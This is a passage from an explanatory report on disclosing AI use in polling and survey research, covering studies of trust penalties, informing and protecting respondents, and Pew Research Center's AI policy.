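### What disclosure does to trust

Most experiments have found that disclosing AI use reduces trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this on tasks ranging from communication and analytics to art. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in each one, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still fell.

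Disclosing AI use may reduce trust in the researcher more than trust in the result. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which a label about AI did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text, but made its writer seem less qualified and less hard-working. If a pollster discloses AI coding, readers might similarly accept the 31% but think less of the firm.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. This is a reason to disclose, but often not a sufficient one. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a pollster by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds, and outsiders are unlikely to find out that a model coded the answers to one open question. Pollsters who think only of their reputation will therefore often say nothing.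 A rule that everyone follows partly solves this, because a firm that discloses no longer looks worse than its competitors, although trust in all of them may fall.

It is uncertain whether the penalty for disclosing AI use will last, as University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* acknowledges. The best evidence that it can disappear comes from Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*. They asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of computer code, with randomly varied labels. When the label said the author had used AI, ratings of the author's competence fell by only 0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. Labels could affect the engineers' ratings, since describing the author as junior did lower them.

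Familiarity with AI is a likely explanation, since 98% of these engineers used it to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company. Reviewers there who had not adopted AI rated AI users' competence 0.46 standard deviations lower, while those who had adopted it rated them almost the same (a difference of 0.02). However, Butler and colleagues did not test how many of the Microsoft engineers noticed the AI label. If many missed it, their study would understate the penalty.

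The general public is probably less relaxed about AI than Microsoft's engineers. *How would Americans react if they learned AI was used* (Kennedy, 2025) reports a Pew survey in which 5,023 US adults imagined learning afterwards that AI had been involved in each of seven cases, including a political speech, a news article and a painting. Reactions leaned negative in all seven, although many people said their view would not change.

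The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) gave 40 people political and lifestyle news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. They found that not every disclosure lowered trust, and they described a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news. The study is too small to show how long a disclosure should be.

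None of these studies used a poll. A direct test could show people the same survey result with one of three notes: no mention of AI, a sentence stating that AI coded the answers, or that sentence plus the result of a human check. The third version would show whether evidence of accuracy reduces the penalty. It might, since people who think AI is accurate reacted less strongly.

Such a test should also include results of different quality, because a loss of trust is sometimes justified. People should trust Heartland Forward's maternal-health figures less once they know that nobody answered the questions. Disclosure does harm when it makes people doubt a sound result, such as a job-loss figure that the researchers corrected with 200 hand-coded answers. If a note lowers trust equally in both cases, it makes readers more suspicious without helping them tell which results are sound.

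### Telling the people who answer

Respondents, by contrast, need to know about AI so that they can decide whether to take part and what to reveal. Even if a model coded every answer perfectly, a respondent might object to a technology company receiving what she wrote. Rothschild and colleagues appeal to the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of ethical principles for research on people. On their reading, people should know about anything in a study that could reasonably affect their willingness to participate. That standard gives researchers little reason to tell respondents that AI helped draft the questions, because the drafting tool receives none of their answers.

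Open-ended answers carry much of the privacy risk because people volunteer details about themselves. An answer such as "I'm the only pharmacist on the island" can identify its writer even after researchers have deleted names and email addresses. If researchers send this answer to a commercial model, the provider may store it or use it for training, depending on the terms of service. Rothschild and colleagues consider disclosure especially important when researchers use the consumer version of an AI product rather than a business one. Researchers can reduce the risk by removing identifying details from the text first, or by running an open model on their own computers.

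Ordinary consent may not cover the use of AI tools. Qualitative researchers interviewed for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024) wondered whether the usual agreement to share data with third parties protects participants enough when the third party is an AI company. In *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool* (2024), some researchers had told participants only that they used "AI models", to avoid confusing them with the term "language model". The simpler term is fine as long as the notice explains who receives the answers and how long they keep them.

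Some platforms leave this explanation to their customers. Survicate's *Notify your respondents about AI survey in your text question* warns that the company's AI follow-up questions share respondents' data with an external service, and advises customers to tell respondents beforehand and let them skip the question. Gallup notes that researchers who use AI to conduct telephone interviews must also consider national laws on consent, data storage and automated calls.

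Openness can conflict with respondents' privacy. Publishing all 1,000 answers with their codes would let anyone check the model's coding, but it might let someone identify the pharmacist. The AAPOR code requires members to consider what readily available AI tools could uncover before they release such information. The researchers could publish the codes and the results of their check, and share the full answers only with researchers who agree to protect them.

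People's willingness to participate may depend on these details. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to rate descriptions of studies in which participants would talk to a language model. Removing identifying details and asking for explicit consent made people more willing to take part, while longer storage and wider access made them less willing. Surprisingly, they were no less willing when a company rather than a federal body managed the model, and they were more willing when the researchers would use the data to train or personalise it. They were responding to hypothetical studies, none of which involved AI coding of survey answers.

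Some people refuse AI interviews. Fintan Smith, co-founder of the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, told New Statesman (2026) that some respondents object to talking to a chatbot. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), 86% of respondents who completed a survey with an AI interviewer had a neutral or positive experience, but this figure leaves out everyone who hung up.

Refusals would be a particular problem for a survey about AI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 willing respondents are very worried about AI, and 20% of them leave when they read that AI will process their answers, compared with 2% of the others. The survey then has 160 very worried people among 944 respondents, or 17% instead of 20%. Weighting by age and education would not fix this if the worried people who left had the same mix of ages and education as everyone else. Hiding the use of AI might keep them in the survey, but it would deny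 a choice to the people who care most about it. It would be better to offer them an alternative, such as having a person code their answers.

Knowing about the AI may also change what people write. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when they think AI is assessing them, because they expect it to value analytical traits. The research consisted of twelve studies with over 13,000 participants (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, 2025). *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants in a bargaining game acted more fairly when they believed they were training an AI to play it.

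Both situations differ from an ordinary survey. Job applicants have a lot to gain from impressing an assessor, but someone who writes "losing my job" in an anonymous questionnaire gains nothing by impressing the software that sorts the answers. Any effect on the worry question is therefore probably smaller, but it could take other forms, such as shorter answers or jokes aimed at the software.

Researchers could measure this by telling a random half of respondents about the AI before the worry question and the other half straight after it, who could then withdraw their answer before it goes to the model. Rothschild and colleagues accept delayed disclosure in some studies where earlier notice would spoil the results, if the risks are minimal and the researchers document their reasons. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference in the job-loss figure would be about 6 points,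 so only a large effect would be clear.

For most surveys, a short, neutral notice at the start is the sensible choice. The consent form reproduced in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* told respondents that they might receive follow-up questions from an AI chatbot, then asked them to agree or decline. It did not suggest what kind of answers to give.

### Pew Research Center's policy

*How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) sets out Pew's general policy on AI, as updated in September 2026. People choose the topics, answer the surveys, and write and review the reports. Researchers may use AI to write computer code for their analysis and to code open-ended answers. Pew is also experimenting with AI for early copy editing and for turning finished research into social media posts. It promises to describe any "meaningful use" of AI in research, such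 as coding answers, in the report's methodology section.

This is close to the task force's minimum, and it usefully adds a list of things Pew doesn't use AI for. The policy also creates little extra work, because one page covers every survey. But Deane doesn't define "meaningful" or promise accuracy figures, and although people decide what to ask, the policy leaves open whether AI may help word or test the questions.

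Pew also promises never to expose respondents' personal identifying information to any "open, public AI tool". That rules out pasting a list of names into a free chatbot. It is less clear whether the promise covers an answer like the pharmacist's, which contains no name, or AI services that Pew might use under a private contract.

Writing analysis scripts is the hardest use of AI to classify. The AAPOR code requires disclosure when AI processes data or produces estimates, but here AI only writes the instructions, and ordinary software carries them out. Suppose an AI assistant writes a script to weight the survey, and the script drops, without warning, everyone who left their age blank. The published figures are then wrong. Unlike a language model's judgement about an ambiguous answer, a script can be read line by line and tested on invented data with a known result. Readers could find the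 error if the script were published, but not from a note saying that AI helped write it.
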